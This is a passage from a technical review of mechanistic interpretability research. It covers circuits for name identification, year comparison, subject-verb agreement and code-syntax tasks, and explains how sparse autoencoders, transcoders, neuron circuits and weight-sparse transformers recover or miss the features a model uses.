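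Automatic search does not necessarily do better than the original manual work. Rai and colleagues used a gradient-based method to find circuits for this task in GPT-2. When tested on the kind of sentence used to find them, the circuits had a faithfulness of −0.12 when "Mary" came first and 0.12 when "John" did.

### Looking for the circuit's features with autoencoders

The circuit shows which heads pass information to one another, and the patching experiments suggest what that information is. Researchers therefore know roughly which features to expect, which makes the task a useful test for SAEs. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) described each sentence by three properties: the correct name, the repeated name and which of the two comes first.

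They built a reference list of features directly from these labels. The feature for "Mary" as the correct name is

u(correct = Mary) = average activity when the correct name is Mary − average activity over all sentences

They calculated the other features in the same way. They then approximated a head's activity on any sentence as the overall average plus three features, one for each property. Replacing the activity with this approximation largely preserved the model's performance, and swapping one feature for another changed the corresponding property and left the others mostly unchanged. Because the three properties came from the circuit, these results are a new kind of evidence for the original account.

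SAEs trained on sentences from the task also preserved the model's performance well, while those trained on ordinary web text did not. For editing a single property, the standard SAE trained on task sentences was much worse than the reference features. Newer designs came close to the reference features, especially top-k SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features active on each input. In these tests, the researchers could choose whichever SAE features worked best for each edit, even if no one could interpret them.

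### A needed feature that the autoencoder misses

The clearest failure was in the queries of name mover 10.0 at the last word of the sentence. These queries contain information about both the correct name and the repeated name, and removing either changes the logit difference by about 0.5. The features for the correct name are slightly larger.

Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs on these queries with up to 8,192 features and a wide range of penalties. They counted a name as found if some feature had an F1 score of at least 0.5 for it. The F1 score combines precision, the share of the feature's activations that are correct, with recall, the share of relevant sentences on which it is active. The best SAEs found features for about 85% of the 216 names as the correct name, but no SAE found features for more than 22 names as the repeated name.

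The researchers tested whether size was the cause by subtracting part of the correct-name feature from each activity vector before training the SAE. The more they subtracted, the more of the repeated names the SAE found. The same bias appeared with artificial data made by adding two random vectors, one slightly longer on average than the other. This is good evidence that SAEs favour higher-magnitude features even when the model depends equally on smaller ones.

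The training objective shows how a modest difference in size can have such a large effect. Suppose a feature has length v and is at right angles to the others. If the SAE leaves it out, the squared error is v². If the SAE includes it with the best activation, v − λ/2, the error and the penalty together come to λv − λ²/4. The saving is therefore

v² − (λv − λ²/4) = (v − λ/2)²

With λ = 4, encoding a feature of length 2.5 reduces the SAE's loss by 0.25. Encoding one of length 3, which is 20% longer, reduces it by 1, four times as much.

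A researcher who drew a circuit from these SAE features would see that head 10.0 uses the correct name but could easily miss that it also uses the repeated one. They could also misread the effect of the correct name. The reference features show that the correct name in these queries lowers the head's attention to that name, and that the information comes from name movers 9.6 and 9.9. Ablating those two heads should therefore increase the attention of 10.0 to "Mary", which is one possible source of the compensation that Wang and colleagues observed.

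An SAE can lack a feature for a particular name and still encode that name. It might represent names through overlapping groups, so that "John" is the only name two groups share. If a feature fires equally often on ten names, its precision for any one of them is 0.1 and its F1 score is at most 0.18, although two or three such features together could identify the name exactly. Makelov and colleagues think their SAEs often did something like this. In the artificial data, the bias also weakened and eventually disappeared as they lowered the required F1 score.

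The SAEs also split single properties into multiple features. The order of the names has only two possible values, but the SAEs often used ten or more features for it, each active on a small set of sentences with no evident theme. The features were more similar between training runs than chance would predict, so random variation in training does not fully explain them. The researchers reproduced the effect with two overlapping clouds of random points in 100 dimensions. In that setting, an SAE with 1,000 features had a lower loss than an ideal one with a single feature for each cloud, even with unlimited data. The extra features help reconstruct the scatter within each cloud, which is much larger than the distance between the clouds.

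An SAE can make a strong feature look like several weak ones by splitting it. Suppose a property changes the logit difference by 1 on half of all sentences, for an average effect of 0.5. If an SAE splits it into ten features that each fire on a different tenth of those sentences, removing any one of them has an average effect of 0.05. A circuit that keeps only features with an average effect above 0.1 would include the unsplit feature but leave out all ten pieces.

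## Comparing years in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small's choice between "Mary" and "John" has one correct answer, but other tasks have many. After "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", any ending from 33 to 99 makes sense, and the model should prefer these to the endings up to 32. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) traces how GPT-2 small does this.

They generated 10,000 such sentences with different start years and 120 nouns for things that last, such as "dynasty" and "pilgrimage". They left out years that the tokenizer keeps whole, such as 1700, so that the last two digits always formed a token of their own. If s is the ending of the start year and p(y) the probability of the ending y, their main measure was

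probability difference = sum of p(y) for y > s − sum of p(y) for y ≤ s

GPT-2 small scored 0.817 on average. If nearly all the probability goes to two-digit endings, the valid ones receive about 91% of it. A model that always answered 99 would score 1 without using the start year. The researchers therefore also measured how sharply the probabilities change around the start year, as p(s + 1) − p(s − 1), which averaged 0.060. The probabilities fall again 15 to 20 years after the start year, perhaps because most wars and pilgrimages in the training text are shorter than that.

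### From the start year to the later endings

Hanna and colleagues used path patching, as in the study of the name task. Their second prompt was the same sentence with a start year ending in 01. A part that normally raises the endings above 32 then raises those above 01, including the wrong ones from 02 to 32.

The circuit they found consists of seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 and the MLP layers 8 to 11, counted from zero. At the last position, the heads attend to "32" and copy it forward. Of all the tokens in the vocabulary, "32" is the one whose score their output raises most. That output can't be the answer, since 32 is itself an invalid ending, but it gives the MLP layers the number they need. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of the endings above the start year, and MLP 11 raises roughly the first 50 of them. MLP 8 shows no such pattern and works mainly by supplying the later layers.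 The researchers separated the two kinds of effect by patching each layer's direct path to the logits and its paths through later MLPs:

| Layer | Drop in performance, direct path | Drop in performance, through later MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | 14% | 39% |
| MLP 9 | 28% | 32% |
| MLP 10 | 56% | 16% |

The figures add up to well over 100%, so they are not shares of a single total. Patching a layer with its 01 values also makes it favour wrong endings, which does more damage than removing its output would.

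To test the circuit, the researchers gave the real start year only to the circuit's connections and 01 to everything else. The probability difference was 0.727, about 89% of the whole model's. The change around the start year was 0.080, sharper than in the whole model. When they gave 01 to the circuit and the real year to the rest, the probability difference fell to −0.366. A negative difference makes sense if the circuit now favours the years just after 01, most of which are too early.

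This version of the circuit starts at the attention heads. A longer version adds MLPs 0 to 3 and three heads in layer 0 to show where the attention heads get the start year. It scored 0.715, although the heads' queries still received the normal input.

Automatic searches have since found circuits for the same task. *EAP-GP* (2025) reports normalised faithfulness between 96% and 100% in GPT-2 small, but its circuits typically had too many connections to draw in a readable diagram. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports that circuits that distinguish between token positions need orders of magnitude fewer connections for similar faithfulness.

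### A preference built from partial contributions

This task suits a study of strength because the output is a graded preference over nearly a hundred endings, and several layers each supply part of it. Suppose the start year ends in 32, the only possible endings are 20, 40 and 60, and all three begin with a logit of 0. Two MLP layers then add the following:

| | 20 | 40 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First MLP adds | −1 | +1 | 0 |
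| Second MLP adds | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Total | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability with both | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Probability without the first | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Probability with neither | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

With both layers, the probability difference is 0.95. Removing either one lowers it by 0.13, to 0.82, and removing both lowers it by 0.62, to 0.33. Each layer looks weak on its own because the other already keeps the probability of 20 low. Removing the first layer also makes 60 almost three times as likely as 40. This change matters, but the probability difference barely reflects it because both count as valid.

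The same holds inside a layer. MLP 10 has 3,072 neurons, and Hanna and colleagues found that patching most of them one at a time had almost no effect. The correct cutoff moves with the start year, but the start year can only change how much a neuron writes, not which endings it favours relative to others, so no neuron can make the comparison alone. Summing the contributions of the ten most important neurons gives a rough version of the right pattern, and summing 100 or 200 gives a sharper one.

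The researchers also found a prominent pattern with little measurable effect. When they plotted the first two principal components of the residual stream entering MLP 8, the start years appeared in order along a curve. The curve resembles the circle in the modular addition models, but deleting the two plotted components changed little, whereas deleting the key frequencies in those models ruined performance. Even after the researchers erased all the information about the start year that a linear method could read from the heads' output, the probability difference remained 0.647. The curve may be a by-product of how the model stores numbers, or one of several forms in which the start year reaches the MLP layers.

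### The same circuit on other prompts

If the circuit compares numbers in general, it should also work in other sentences. By itself, it recovered 98.8% of the model's performance on sentences of the form "The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17", and 88.9% on price ranges, such as a watch that costs from $1732 to $17-something. It recovered only 67.8% on a rising list of years, but adding MLP 7 and two more heads raised this to 90.3%.

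The model also uses the circuit where it shouldn't. After "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", the ending should be smaller than 32, but GPT-2 small gives larger ones higher probability, and Hanna and colleagues traced this to the same circuit. The model makes the same mistake with years BC. On "1732 is smaller than 17", where the circuit would help, the model uses other heads and MLP layers and repeats 32. The sentence's form, rather than the comparison it calls for, seems to activate the circuit.

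These results don't show how the MLP layers identify the larger endings. Hanna and colleagues point out that the layers could contain a memorised list of later endings for each start year, and the heads could select which list to use. Breaking the MLP layers into features might help to test this.

### Transcoders that write to several layers

An ordinary transcoder imitates a single MLP layer. When several layers in a row do parts of one job, as MLPs 8 to 11 do here, separate transcoders may need a new feature in each layer for the same thing. Researchers at Anthropic introduced the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) in *Circuit Tracing* to avoid such duplicates. A CLT feature reads the residual stream at one layer, but it has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The CLT's imitation of the output of layer m is therefore

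ŷ_m = W_0→m z_0 + W_1→m z_1 + … + W_m→m z_m + b_m

where z_0 holds the activations of the features that read at layer 0, and W_0→m holds the vectors they write to layer m.

In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire tried the method on the year task because that task has a known circuit that relies on MLP layers. Goodfire trained a CLT on GPT-2 small with 100 million tokens of web text. The CLT had 49,152 features per layer, or 589,824 across the model's 12 layers. With that many layers, it needed 78 decoder matrices containing about 2.9 billion parameters, more than 20 times as many as GPT-2 small has.

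The best CLT had 79 active features on average and a token accuracy of 59%. Token accuracy normally means how often the model's top prediction stays the same when the CLT replaces all the MLP layers. With errors this frequent, an explanation of the replacement might not fit GPT-2. Goodfire therefore used a local replacement model, which adds the CLT's error back at every layer and position of a given prompt. Shi and colleagues explain that such a model also fixes the attention patterns and the scaling in layer normalisation at their values on that prompt, which makes the connections between features linear. Researchers can then draw an attribution graph, which shows how much each token, feature and error contributes to later features and to the logits.

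*CLT-Forge* (2026) trained CLTs for GPT-2 and a one-billion-parameter Llama model that explained 70% to 80% of the variance and had replacement scores of about 0.8. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that a graph traces back to the input tokens instead of to errors, so the graphs leave about a fifth of that influence unexplained. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report in a 2025 review by five research groups, including Goodfire, that CLTs generally had better replacement scores on GPT-2 than one-layer transcoders with about as many parameters, though the gap was not dramatic.

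### Which parts of the circuit the features matched

Goodfire drew the graph for one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". For each of the ten highest logits, the researchers took the 16 features that contributed most. They then ran about 100 prompts with different start years and calculated how much each feature raised or lowered every possible ending. These are some of the features they selected by hand for discussion:

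| Feature | Start years on which it acts | Endings it raises |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | Nearly all, with little difference between them | Above 12, and especially above 60 |
| 461858 | 06 to 14 | About 10 to 30 |
| 349410 | 11 only | Around 11 |
| 402486 | Below 27 | Low numbers |
| 399423 | Odd numbers | Even numbers |
| 475549 | Some that end in 1 | Those that end in 2 |

The graph recovered the outline of the circuit. Its features lay mostly on paths from the "11" in 1711 to the last position, and several in the later layers made larger endings more likely. Some of the features also fired before the largest number in lists of prices or percentages, which fits the earlier finding that the circuit works on price ranges.

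The individual features were harder to reconcile with the neurons. Feature 425104 contributed most to the ending 18, but it would also favour 62 after a start year of 1790. In ordinary text, it fired on the later years in a passage, as if it depended on the earlier ones. Goodfire could not explain this mismatch. Feature 349410 looks like an entry in a list of answers, and feature 402486 favours smaller numbers, which are often wrong for this task.

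The feature for even numbers ranked sixth of 146 by its contribution to the ending 20, but it may contribute almost nothing to the comparison. After 1711, half of the valid endings from 12 to 99 are even, and so are half of the invalid ones from 02 to 11. Raising all even endings equally would therefore barely change the difference in probability between valid and invalid endings. Hanna and colleagues ranked neurons by their effect on this difference, whereas Goodfire ranked features by their effect on single logits, which picks out any feature that affects the prediction, whether or not it helps with the comparison.

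Goodfire examined only features at the last position and did not study which heads move the start year there. Tracing this with a CLT is difficult because dozens of heads can carry part of one connection between features. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, eased the problem by retraining GPT-2 small until only 0.22% of its attention links were active, with almost no rise in loss. In ten attribution graphs, some of them for the year task, explaining 90% of a connection took 3.4 times fewer heads than in the original model. However, the retrained model may carry the year differently than the original does.

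### Testing a method on a known circuit

The choice of prompt is one of at least two possible causes of the narrow features. A graph for 1711 can only contain features that are active on 1711, so it will favour features specific to that year. Goodfire suggests that combining many prompts might give a cleaner circuit.

The other is the CLT's training, which rewards having few active features. Suppose GPT-2 combines ten neurons for every start year. A CLT could copy all ten, or it could learn a separate feature for each of the 97 start years, so that only one would be active at a time. With 49,152 features per layer, it has ample room for those 97. Lindsey and colleagues think the narrowness probably does come from how sparse transcoders represent a computation. They report the same for addition, where attribution graphs show features for particular combinations of inputs but not the helix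 that other researchers found.

The CLT may also place some computation in earlier layers than GPT-2 does. Feature 425104 reads at layer 8, and if Goodfire numbered the features layer by layer, all nine features Goodfire describes read at layers 7 to 9. In GPT-2, MLP 8 acts mostly through later MLPs, and MLP 10 has the largest direct effect of the layers in the table above. A CLT feature at layer 8 can write directly to the later layers' outputs, so two steps in the model can appear as one in the graph. Nine hand-picked features are too few to show that this happened.

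The known circuit is not understood in enough detail to choose between these explanations. Hanna and colleagues established which heads and layers matter and what they contribute, but not how the MLP layers make the comparison. The CLT results largely match what they did establish. If GPT-2 stores a list of endings for each start year, the narrow features are closer to the truth than the neurons suggest.

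Goodfire's evidence also consists of calculated contributions, not experiments that remove or alter the features in GPT-2. If feature 461858 represents something the model uses, removing its output should weaken the preference for endings between about 10 and 30 after 1711, without changing the prediction after 1750.

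## Matching a verb to its subject

In "The keys that the man holds are", the verb "are" agrees with "keys", although the nearest noun, "man", is singular. A model has to detect that "keys" is plural, carry that information past the clause "that the man holds", and use it to choose the verb.

Marks and colleagues built circuits for this task out of SAE features and tested them by ablation, a step that Goodfire's study of the year task lacked. They examined Pythia-70M and, for comparison, a Gemma 2 model with two billion parameters, on four types of sentence:

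| What separates subject and verb | Example | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The parents | is / are |
| Nothing, but another noun comes first | The athlete that the managers | likes / like |
| A relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does / do |
| A prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | has / have |

Each sentence has a partner that differs only in whether the subject is singular or plural.

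### Estimating effects from gradients

The SAEs for Pythia-70M contain more than 600,000 features, each of which can be active at any token position. Patching them one at a time would take far too many runs, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients. If m is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is", the simplest estimate of a feature's effect is

(slope of m with respect to the feature) × (value on the partner sentence − value on the original)

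If the slope is 0.5 and the feature's value rises from 0 on "The teacher" to 4 on "The teachers", the estimated effect is 0.5 × 4 = 2. Two forward runs and one backward run give this estimate for every feature at once.

The estimate fails if the slope changes as a rises. Suppose the feature matters only above 1, so that m rises by ReLU(a − 1). Raising a from 0 to 4 then raises m by 3, but the estimate is zero because the slope at 0 is zero. Integrated gradients, the method Marks and colleagues used for their circuits, averages the slope at ten evenly spaced values from 0 to 4. Eight lie above 1, so the average slope is 0.8 and the estimate is 3.2.

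### Where to draw the line

A feature enters the circuit if the size of its average effect over all the sentence pairs, whether positive or negative, exceeds a threshold. For sentences with a relative clause, Marks and colleagues set Pythia's threshold at 0.1, or a change of about 10% in the ratio of the two verbs' probabilities. They set it at 0.2 for the two sentence types in which nothing separates subject and verb. The thresholds for Gemma ranged from 0.073 to 0.5. The researchers chose these values by hand to keep the number of features they had to label manageable. A feature with an effect of 0.15 would therefore be strong enough for one of Pythia's circuits but too weak for another.

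Weak features can matter a great deal together. Suppose one feature has an effect of 1, ten have an effect of 0.3 and a hundred have an effect of 0.05, and the effects simply add up:

| Threshold | Features in the circuit | Share of the total effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 11 | 44% |
| 0.02 | 111 | 100% |

The real circuits behaved similarly. With a threshold of 0.1, the relative-clause circuit had 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, and a faithfulness of only 0.21 in both. As the researchers lowered the threshold, the circuits grew and faithfulness rose. Averaged over the four types of sentence, about 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia's performance, and about 500 for most of Gemma's. Pythia's jump from 0.21 with 86 nodes to more than half with 100 is surprisingly large, possibly because the second figure is an average and sentences with a relative clause may be harder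 than the rest.

In the modular addition model, deleting the weak frequencies improved the predictions. In the small language models, by contrast, the features below the threshold account for much of the behaviour. The strongest features are still hard to replace, because ablating only a few nodes of a feature circuit eliminated the model's performance.

These scores leave out the first third of each circuit because features in the early layers often respond to particular words. The test sentences contained different words from the sentences the researchers had used to find the circuit, so those features might not have responded to them.

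### Two routes from the subject to the verb

Marks and colleagues labelled the features in the relative-clause circuits by hand and found two routes. Both begin with features that are active at the subject and detect whether it is singular or plural. On the first route, these features promote matching verb forms in general. On the second, other features recognise where the clause begins and ends. Attention then moves the subject's number to the last word of the clause, where further features promote singular or plural verbs.

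Gemma also has features that keep track of number across a whole noun phrase. One is active on the words of a plural noun phrase but not on a singular phrase nested inside it, so in "the keys that the man holds" it would be inactive on "the man".

The circuits for relative clauses and prepositional phrases shared more than 85% of their features in each model, so each model seems to handle the two constructions in much the same way. These circuits overlapped less with the circuits for the other two sentence types, as one would expect if those sentences don't need the second route.

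### What the autoencoders leave out

Marks and colleagues kept each SAE's error as a node of the circuit and added it back to the SAE's reconstruction, so the model's own computation did not change. They estimated the error's effect the same way as a feature's. This shows how much of the behaviour passes through activity the SAE has not captured, but not what that activity represents. Deleting the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the model, while deleting those in the attention and MLP layers did less damage.

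The size of an error is a poor guide to its importance. In Pythia's second MLP layer, the SAE captured 85% of the variance and preserved 95% of the improvement in loss that the layer provides. In the third, it captured 99% of the variance but preserved only 88% of the improvement.

Errors also change when researchers intervene on a feature. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) studied this in Pythia-70M with SAEs that keep only the 16 highest-scoring features at each position. In 84% of cases, setting one feature to zero changed which features the next layer's SAE selected. Gradient-based graphs miss such changes because they are computed with the selection held fixed. When Li reapplied the selection rule after each estimated change, the median error in the predicted feature values, relative to the size of the true change, fell from 0.739 to 0.121.

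On subject-verb agreement, however, these more accurate feature values predicted the model's output less accurately, with an average error in the logit difference of 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the original method and 0.237 for predicting no change. When one feature replaces another just above the cutoff, the SAE's error shifts in the opposite direction and cancels much of the apparent change. The switch is therefore partly a product of the SAE's selection rule. This is less of a problem for the original circuits, because Marks and colleagues used Pythia SAEs with a ReLU, which has no fixed limit on the number of active features. In a pair of ReLU SAEs that Li tested, features that switched on or off accounted for only 5% of the change.

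### Removing an unwanted cue from a classifier

If the feature labels are right, removing selected features should change the model's behaviour predictably. Marks and colleagues tested this on a classifier that used Pythia-70M's internal activity to distinguish biographies of professors from those of nurses. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender alone. The test data contained equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

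The researchers found a circuit of 67 features for the classifier and examined them. They judged 55 irrelevant to profession, including one that responds to female-related words in biographies of women, and set those 55 to zero.

| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | Accuracy on the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 random features removed | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% |
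| 55 irrelevant features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Same, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The groups in the last column are male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Agreement of 50% with gender means the classifier's answers no longer reveal gender. With retraining, the edited classifier did almost as well as one trained on balanced data, although the researchers had used no balanced data to edit it. This result is better evidence for their interpretation of the features than the labels alone. In Gemma, removing the features raised accuracy on profession from 67.7% to only 76.0%, but retraining brought it to 95.0%.

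The result also shows that a feature can have a strong causal effect without being relevant to the task. Most of the features in the classifier's circuit were there because the classifier relied on the wrong cue.

### The same task in neurons

Marks and colleagues also built circuits from what they called neurons. These circuits needed about 1,500 nodes to explain half of Pythia's performance and about 50,000 to explain half of Gemma's. Human judges rated the neurons in the agreement circuit at 30 out of 100 for interpretability, and the SAE features at 62. But these "neurons" were single coordinates of the residual stream and of the outputs of the attention and MLP layers. Those coordinates are not special directions in the way that MLP neurons are, and the comparison did not include the MLP neurons themselves.

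*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the same four types of sentence but a much larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. Each circuit was found with 300 sentence pairs and tested on 40. Replacing the coordinates of the MLP layers' outputs with the MLP neurons made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With integrated gradients, the neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features.

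A different way of estimating effects, described by Jafari and colleagues in *RelP* (2025), closed the remaining gap. It computes the gradient as if each nonlinear step were a multiplication by a fixed number, taken from the model's run on the actual sentence. For example, Llama's nonlinear function multiplies its input x by a number σ(x) between 0 and 1. At x = −1.28 the function is flat, so an ordinary gradient assigns no effect to anything that acts through x. RelP holds σ(x) fixed at 0.22, so it assigns some effect. It also needs only one backward run, whereas Arora and colleagues used ten for integrated gradients.

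With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores, both when only the circuit ran and when the researchers removed it. Arora and colleagues say roughly 100 in their summary. They conclude that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for circuits as SAE features, meaning that a circuit of neurons explains the behaviour as well as an equally small circuit of SAE features.

### How far the comparison goes

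The design supports that conclusion for the SAEs they tested. They compared neurons and features on the same sentences, with the same ablations and the same range of circuit sizes. The comparison favoured the SAEs, because their circuits could include error nodes, each of which counts as one node but may contain whatever the SAE failed to capture. Tests on two Gemma 2 models, including the one that Marks and colleagues had studied, also supported the conclusion.

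The figure of 200 neurons covers only the MLP part of the circuit. The experiment ablated only MLP neurons, so the attention heads that carry the subject's number to the verb still worked normally. Marks and colleagues included attention and the residual stream in their circuits, so their 100 nodes cannot be compared directly with these 200 neurons.

The result also depends on the search method. RelP improved the neuron circuits considerably, the circuits from SAEs on MLP outputs only slightly, and the circuits from SAEs on the residual stream not at all. A method that ranks SAE features badly makes their circuits look larger than they need to be, so a better ranking could restore some of the SAEs' advantage. Better SAEs could also help, since the ones for Llama had only 8 times as many features as the activity had dimensions, compared with 64 times for Pythia.

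Even a small circuit can be hard to read. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete neuron circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily. In a separate test, they traced how a chat-trained version of Llama names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found 257 neurons with large effects and selected 23 by hand whose descriptions were particularly meaningful.

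SAE features and neurons also overlap. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two SAEs on the output of an MLP layer in a four-billion-parameter Gemma model. Only 4.39% of the features closely matched a single neuron, but they made up 19.2% of all activations. The second SAE contained 83% of these features, compared with 1.2% of the others.

### Eighteen neurons and one attention head

Arora and colleagues suggest that newer MLP designs may have made neurons sparser, in which case their finding might not hold for the older Pythia models. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) used sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are" to find a small neuron circuit in Pythia-1B, which has one billion parameters.

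The circuit consists of 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons at the subject strengthen the signal for number and respond more to plural nouns than to singular ones. The head, in layer 13, carries the signal to the last word. Eight neurons in the final two layers then adjust the scores of the verbs, some in favour of the correct form and some against it.

The whole model favoured the correct verb by 3.48 in log probability. Replacing the circuit's activity with its average reduced this to 0.76, a drop of 78%. Giving the circuit its activity from the partner sentence changed the preference to −2.29, a shift 83% as large as the one that swapping the subject itself produces. On Wikipedia examples, the figures were 73% and 82%. These percentages can't be compared with the faithfulness scores above, because Yao and colleagues changed the circuit while the rest of the model ran normally,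 whereas faithfulness measures what the circuit does alone.

They also chose some of the circuit's parts by hand. After ranking the neurons with RelP, they added some that another method had found and removed those that made little difference. They left out a second attention head that carries part of the signal, and also the first MLP layer, because ablating it damages the whole model. The circuit is therefore one small route through the model and not its complete mechanism for agreement.

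The researchers also followed ten Pythia models with 410 million parameters through training. By step 2,000 of 143,000, the models' median accuracy at choosing the right verb for both sentences of a pair was 97%. The number of neurons at the subject needed for half the effect then generally fell, although accuracy did not improve. In two models, this number rose again after the training loss suddenly worsened. So a neuron that seems necessary early in training may not be needed later, even though the model's answers hardly change.

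For the head in layer 13 of Pythia-1B, a single direction was a better unit than individual neurons. The head's values have 256 dimensions, but Yao and colleagues found one direction that accounted for essentially all of the head's effect on agreement. Replacing the activity in the other 255 dimensions with its average slightly strengthened the preference for the correct verb.

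## Closing quotes and brackets in code

In Pythia and Llama, researchers could read the circuit for verb agreement only after choosing a unit to describe it in, such as SAE features, neurons or a single direction. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) changed the training instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be exactly zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few other parts of the model. Code suits this work because its syntax often allows only one correct next token. Researchers had already traced one code circuit, which fills in argument names in a Python docstring, in a small ordinary transformer.

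### Training with most weights at zero

The models follow the design of GPT-2. Most have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions. The training text was Python code generated by two of OpenAI's larger models, and part of it was deliberately simple and repetitive.

After every training step, Gao and colleagues set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, judging size by absolute value. If a matrix holds the weights 0.9, −0.6, 0.2 and −0.1 and the rule keeps two, it becomes 0.9, −0.6, 0 and 0. The next step still computes an update for all four, so a zeroed weight can return if its update makes it larger than one of the weights that were kept. Training starts with every weight in use and lowers the number gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains. Gao and colleagues also limited activations so that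 about a quarter of the values at each point in a layer are nonzero.

One part of the model stays dense, a table that adds a score to each possible next token based only on the current token. With this table, the sparse weights don't need to store common token pairs.

In an ordinary transformer, one can rotate the residual stream without changing the model's behaviour, so its individual coordinates have no special significance. They do in a sparse model, because a rotation would mix the zero weights with the others and make the matrices dense. A single coordinate, which Gao and colleagues call a residual channel, is therefore a reasonable place to look for a feature.

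Sparsity also discourages superposition. If a model spread one concept over 50 channels, every neuron that used the concept would need 50 weights to read it, and few neurons have that many. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao says the main advantage is that one can be sure no interference weights remain. These are connections that superposition creates and that don't help the model.

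### Cutting a model down to one task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations. These are six of them:

| The model must tell | Choice |
|---|---|
| Which quotation mark opened a string | `')` or `")` |
| Whether a list is flat or nested | One closing bracket or two |
| Whether a variable holds a set or a string | `.add` or `+=` |
| Whether a loop began with "for" or "while" | `in` or `:` |
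| Whether a file's name suggests reading or writing | `r` or `w` |
| Whether a loop has one variable or two | `range` or `enumerate` |

The nodes of these circuits are very small. A node is an MLP neuron, one coordinate of a head's queries, keys or values, or the point where a layer reads or writes one residual channel. Each nonzero weight between two nodes is an edge. A neuron that reads one channel and writes to one channel makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

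To find the circuit for a task, the researchers gave every node a switch. If the switch is on, the node works normally. If it is off, the node's activity stays at its average over the training text, which is mean ablation. The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts the switches to minimise

task loss + c × number of nodes left on

where c sets the price of a node. The jump from off to on has no useful gradient, so the method substitutes the slope of a smooth curve. The same nodes stay on for every prompt and at every token position. The final circuit is the one that just reaches a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token.

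At the same task loss, circuits from a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those from a dense model that predicted code equally well. Ablating the circuits alone severely damaged performance, so they were necessary as well as sufficient. Making a model sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Using a larger model with the same number of nonzero weights gave smaller circuits and better predictions.

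Part of the 16-fold difference may come from measuring size mainly by the number of edges. Ten neurons that read from ten channels have 100 edges in a dense model but might have only ten in a sparse one, even though the number of nodes to interpret is the same.

The researchers then studied three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose tasks whose circuits looked simple, so these are favourable cases.

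### Closing a string

The model should continue `print("hello world` with `")`, or with `')` if the string had opened with `('`. The circuit for this choice has 12 nodes and 9 edges, all shown in the researchers' diagram.

Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening token. One is positive on both `("` and `('`, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive on `("` and negative on `('`, so it indicates the type of quotation mark. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron in its keys to determine where it attends, and the second in its values to determine what it copies.

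Suppose the text has four tokens, `print`, `("`, `hello` and `world`. The query at the last token is always the same, and the detector's output makes the opening quote score 5 while every other token scores 0, so the head places 0.98 of its attention on the quote. If the type neuron is +1 there and 0 elsewhere, the head's output is 0.98, which raises the logit of `")`. If the opening token is `('` instead, the type neuron is −1 and the output is −0.98, which raises the logit of `')`.

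Gao and colleagues tested the constant-query simplification on ordinary code as well as on the task. Fixing the query raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they removed the head's output entirely, so the simplified head keeps about 82% of what the real one contributes. Throughout the training text, one of the head's outputs was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero outside strings. The researchers picked this output as a clear example, and other nodes were less clear.

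The circuit's two neurons, one query-key channel and one value channel have only 41 edges in the whole model, 9 of them in the circuit. Because there are so few, the researchers hope one could find such a circuit by following the weights, without choosing a task first.

### Judging how deep a list is

A flat list ends with one closing bracket, while the last row of a nested list ends with two. To choose between them, the model estimates how many brackets are open.

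It starts with the embedding of the opening bracket, which writes to three residual channels. A head in layer 2 combines them into one value, which is high at each opening bracket. The head's queries are almost zero and its keys are constant, so it attends equally to every token and its output is a plain average:

depth signal = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

Here n is the number of tokens so far, and we can take vⱼ to be 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. The head writes the average to a single residual channel, where a stronger activation represents a more deeply nested list.

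A head in layer 4 turns this graded signal into a choice. It uses the signal as its query, and the resulting score competes with an attention sink, a fixed score that draws attention away from the tokens. If the signal is weak, almost all the attention goes to the sink and the head writes nothing, but if it is strong, the attention goes to the tokens and the head's output promotes two closing brackets.

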